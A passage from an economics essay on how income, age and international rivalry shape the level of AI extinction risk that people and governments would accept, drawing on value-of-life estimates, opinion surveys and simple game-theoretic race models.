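Jones points out that this applies to low-income Americans as well as to people in the poorest countries, and that people with different values of γ would also disagree. If the income elasticity of the VSL is below 1, the pattern reverses, and poor people should be more cautious than rich people.

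Nobody can choose a personal level of extinction risk, so any decision overrides some people's preferences.

Suppose half the population consumes $20,000 a year and half consumes $80,000, γ is 2, and AI carries a 5 percent risk. Adopting AI then raises each poorer person's expected welfare by 16.7 in the model's units and lowers each richer person's by 9.0. A planner who maximizes total welfare would adopt AI at this risk, and at any risk up to 6.1 percent.

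Cost-benefit analysis adds up money instead. In this example, an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much to a poorer person as to a richer one, so each unit of a richer person's welfare counts for 16 times as much money. The richer half's loss then outweighs the poorer half's gain by almost nine to one. The highest acceptable risk falls to about 2.8 percent, close to what the richer half would choose alone.

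Both methods assume that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. Poor people have the most to gain from growth if they share in it. But if growth for the poorer half rose only from 2 to 3 percent, the risk those people should accept would fall from 10 to 3.2 percent.

### Burundi and Bermuda

The gap between countries is much wider than in this example. Viscusi and Masterman scaled an American VSL of $9.6 million to 189 countries in proportion to income. The results range from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda, so one Bermudian counts for about as much as 400 Burundians. In a global sum, Bermuda's roughly 64,000 people would have more weight than Burundi's about 14 million.

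With these values, each country's share of the total equals its share of world income. Rich countries have about a sixth of the world's people but would get about 60 percent of the weight. If γ is 2, this makes the global decision more cautious than most people would want. If the elasticity is exactly 1, as Viscusi and Masterman assume, the unequal weights don't change the acceptable risk, because people in every country would accept the same risk for the same percentage gain.

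One response is to value every life equally. American agencies already do this within the United States. Farrow, in *When All Lives Matter Equally*, argues that they thereby apply distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. If the VSL rises with income but the government uses a single figure, it implicitly multiplies each person's own valuation by

(person's income / average income)^(−e),

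where e is the income elasticity of the VSL. With an elasticity of 0.5, Farrow calculates weights of 2.1 for the poorest fifth of American households, 1 for the middle fifth and 0.5 for the richest fifth. Analysts could apply these weights only to deaths, extend them to other health effects, or use them for every cost and benefit.

For extinction, this choice matters more than using a single VSL. A single VSL directs more protection towards poor people when a hazard threatens only some places. But extinction kills everyone, so giving each life the average VSL does not change the total loss. In the two-group example, the acceptable risk stays at 2.8 percent. It rises to between 6 and 7 percent only if the weights also apply to what people gain from growth.

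Using the American VSL for everyone would have a larger effect, since average American income is more than five times the world average. But a government in a poor country could not afford to act on it. At $9.6 million per life, removing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth $960, but income per person in Burundi was $260 a year. People there would have to give up food and medicine for a level of safety they would not choose. This is a good reason not to impose the American value on Burundi's budget, but it doesn't apply if rich countries pay.

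Defenders of unweighted money sums reply that the rich could compensate the poor. In the two-group example, each richer person would give up as much as $33,000 a year to avoid the 5 percent risk, and each poorer person would accept about $10,000 a year to go without AI. (Both sums would have to grow with consumption.) A deal could therefore leave everyone better off than adopting AI would. But the payment would take an eighth of the richer group's consumption, and rich countries give well under 1 percent of their income in foreign aid. If the rich don't pay, refusing AI leaves the poorer half worse off than adopting it would.

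### The old, the ill and the young

Age divides people in a similar way if AI brings medical progress. If a successful launch added 20 years to everyone's life, someone of about 78, with 10 years left, would live longer on average with a launch at any risk below 67 percent. For someone of about 20, with 60 years left, the limit is 25 percent. If future years of life are discounted at 3 percent a year, the limits fall to about 51 and 9 percent.

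They also disagree about waiting. If waiting a year cuts the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, the simple rule from the previous section implies that waiting benefits anyone whose yearly chance of death is below about 1.1 percent. Americans pass that level in their early sixties. A healthy 20-year-old would wait a year even for an improvement of less than 0.1 percentage points.

Serious illness strengthens the case for an early launch only if treatments arrive in time. A patient with six months to live gains nothing from a drug that spends five years in trials, so those who would gain most are probably people who expect to live another five or ten years.

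Farrow notes that a single VSL for all ages implies weights by age, just as a single VSL for all incomes implies weights by income. Counting years of life would give more weight to the young, who would lose the most in an extinction. Elections give them less weight, because children cannot vote.

### Whether richer countries are more cautious

If the value of life rises faster than consumption, people in rich countries should be warier of AI, other things being equal. International surveys offer some support. Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026 and found that concerns about AI were especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

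Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) lists the results by country. In both South Korea and Australia, 76 percent expected fewer jobs, as did 71 percent in the United States. In Nigeria, only 26 percent expected fewer jobs, and 27 percent expected more.

However, job loss is a different risk from death, and richer countries have more of the office jobs that AI might replace. Poorer respondents were also less sure what to expect. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to predict job losses, largely because fewer of them answered "not sure".

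How worried South Koreans appear to be about AI depends on the question asked. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center, compared with about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. South Korea had the least general concern in that survey but shared the greatest pessimism about jobs in the next one. India, a far poorer country, was also near the bottom for concern, at 19 percent, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

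In a Gallup survey of 37 countries reported in September 2026, positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Of the three exceptions, the United States, Egypt and Palestine, only the United States is rich. But Canada, Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Malta all ranked near the top for worry (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Gallup researcher Pablo Diego-Rosell described this worry as a Western phenomenon, and if he is right, income alone cannot be the cause.

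The survey questions closest to physical danger come from the International Social Survey Programme, which covered about 42,000 adults in 29 mostly rich countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports how people felt about riding in a driverless car, having a robot operate on them, and losing jobs to machines. The Philippines, one of the poorest countries in the group, was the most concerned about all three. Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than most with the cars and the surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was between people within the same country. Some interviews date from 2022, so they may not reflect opinion about current AI.

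Several things besides income could explain the pattern in the Pew data:

- **Exposure.** People in richer countries have heard more about AI, and those who have heard more expect greater job losses. Pew's Moira Fagan made this connection, as The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports.
- **Trust in government.** Southeast Asians are among the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their governments to regulate it, according to ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body. Singapore is about as rich as the United States, and Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, counts it among the optimists.
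- **Use.** Gallup found that people who use AI often trust it more and worry less, but Diego-Rosell could not tell which causes which.
- **General mood.** Diego-Rosell also suggested that people who are already anxious may carry that anxiety over to AI.

Opinion can also change much faster than income. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Incomes did not grow nearly enough in those five years to explain this rise.

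The larger difficulty is that people may worry because AI seems dangerous or because even a small danger seems unacceptable, and only the second reason depends on the value of life. Someone who trusts the regulator may expect less danger but be no more willing to accept it. The surveys are compatible with a γ above 1 but give little reason to prefer it to a lower value.

### How much risk people say they would accept

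None of these surveys directly tests the tradeoff by asking people what chance of extinction they would accept for a stated gain in income or lifespan. The closest is an Australian survey of 933 people, in which 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, puts the risk in aviation at 1 in 30 million. Jones's cutoff of 4.9 percent is about 1.5 million times as high.

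The answer is a poor measure of the risk people would accept, because they give up nothing by answering. Most people want every product to be as safe as an airliner until they learn the price. Even so, a gap this large suggests that governments would struggle to win consent for the risks Jones's planner would take.

American polls also show wide support for precaution. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. But few voters prioritize AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of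 their two top issues. People who sincerely expected extinction and valued their lives as the VSL implies should rank AI higher. Some may expect extinction only in the very distant future, or may think that politicians can do nothing about it.

### What developers leave out

Growiec and Prettner describe their planner as deciding in a "first-best world", where someone benevolent weighs all the gains and losses. AI companies weigh only some of them. If a company worth $1 trillion would double in value after successfully releasing a system and be worth nothing after a catastrophe, the release raises its expected value as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 50 percent.

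Suppose also that customers would gain $10 trillion, for a total gain of $11 trillion. At $10 million per American life, the release is worthwhile for the United States only if the risk of extinction is below about 1 in 300. The company ignores both its customers' gains and everyone else's losses, but above that level of risk the losses are larger.

Executives and shareholders would die too, so they have a personal reason to be careful. With γ = 2, very rich people should be especially unwilling to risk their lives for more consumption. They may still go ahead to gain power, prestige or longer lives, or because they think the danger is small.

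Honest mistakes can make matters worse when there are several developers. Suppose the true risk is 5 percent and five companies estimate it at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percent. Their average is right, and each company refuses to launch if it estimates the risk at more than 2 percent. The first company still launches, because its estimate is 1 percent.

### A race between two countries

Rivalry adds another reason to accept more danger. Imagine two equally advanced countries that can either race or wait for safer AI. The numbers here are invented:

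- If both wait, the extinction risk is 2 percent and consumption doubles in both countries.
- If only one races, the risk is 6 percent. Consumption triples in that country and stays the same in the other.
- If both race, the risk is 10 percent, and each has an even chance of being the one whose consumption triples.

The table shows one country's expected utility per year, calculated with the utility function from Jones's model. In the last column, consumption starts at ten times today's American level.

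| Outcome | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 2, ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 6.56 | 6.37 | 6.81 |
| It races, rival waits | 6.67 | 6.27 | 6.55 |
| It waits, rival races | 5.64 | 5.64 | 6.49 |
| Both race | 5.89 | 5.70 | 6.24 |

With logarithmic utility, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 5.89, although each would have gotten 6.56 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to wait is worth little unless someone can enforce it.

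With γ = 2, a country should wait if its rival waits and race if its rival races. Extra consumption is no longer worth the added danger, but neither country wants to wait alone. A country should wait if it is at least 37 percent sure that the other will too. Once both are ten times richer, each should wait even if the other races. A value of life that rises fast enough can therefore end a race for consumption. But most studies find income elasticities for rich countries that imply a γ below 1, which makes racing more tempting than in the first column.

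Governments also fear domination by a rival. Suppose losing the race would mean living under the rival's control, and people today would consider such a life half as good as their present one. With γ = 2, each country should now wait only if it is at least 94 percent sure that the other will, and becoming ten times richer no longer makes waiting the best choice against a rival that races.

This fear can also undermine safety research. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By the simple rule for waiting, a government that sees a 0.1 percent yearly chance of disaster from other causes should launch once AI's risk falls to about 1 percent. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of destruction by an enemy should launch at about 9 percent. If a new safety technique cuts the risk from 12 to 8 percent, the system is safer, but the second government now launches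 at once instead of waiting, at a risk that humanity as a whole should still refuse.

Gan's 12-month limit on delay assumes the rival's speed is fixed. In practice, the rival chooses its speed based on what it expects the leader to do. If each country could inspect the other's data centres and see how much computing power goes into more capable models, both could be more confident that the other was waiting. With γ = 2, that could be enough to stop the race. With logarithmic utility, each country would still gain by breaking the agreement, so inspections would work only alongside a penalty. In the example, a penalty worth about 2 percent of a year's utility would remove the incentive to break it.
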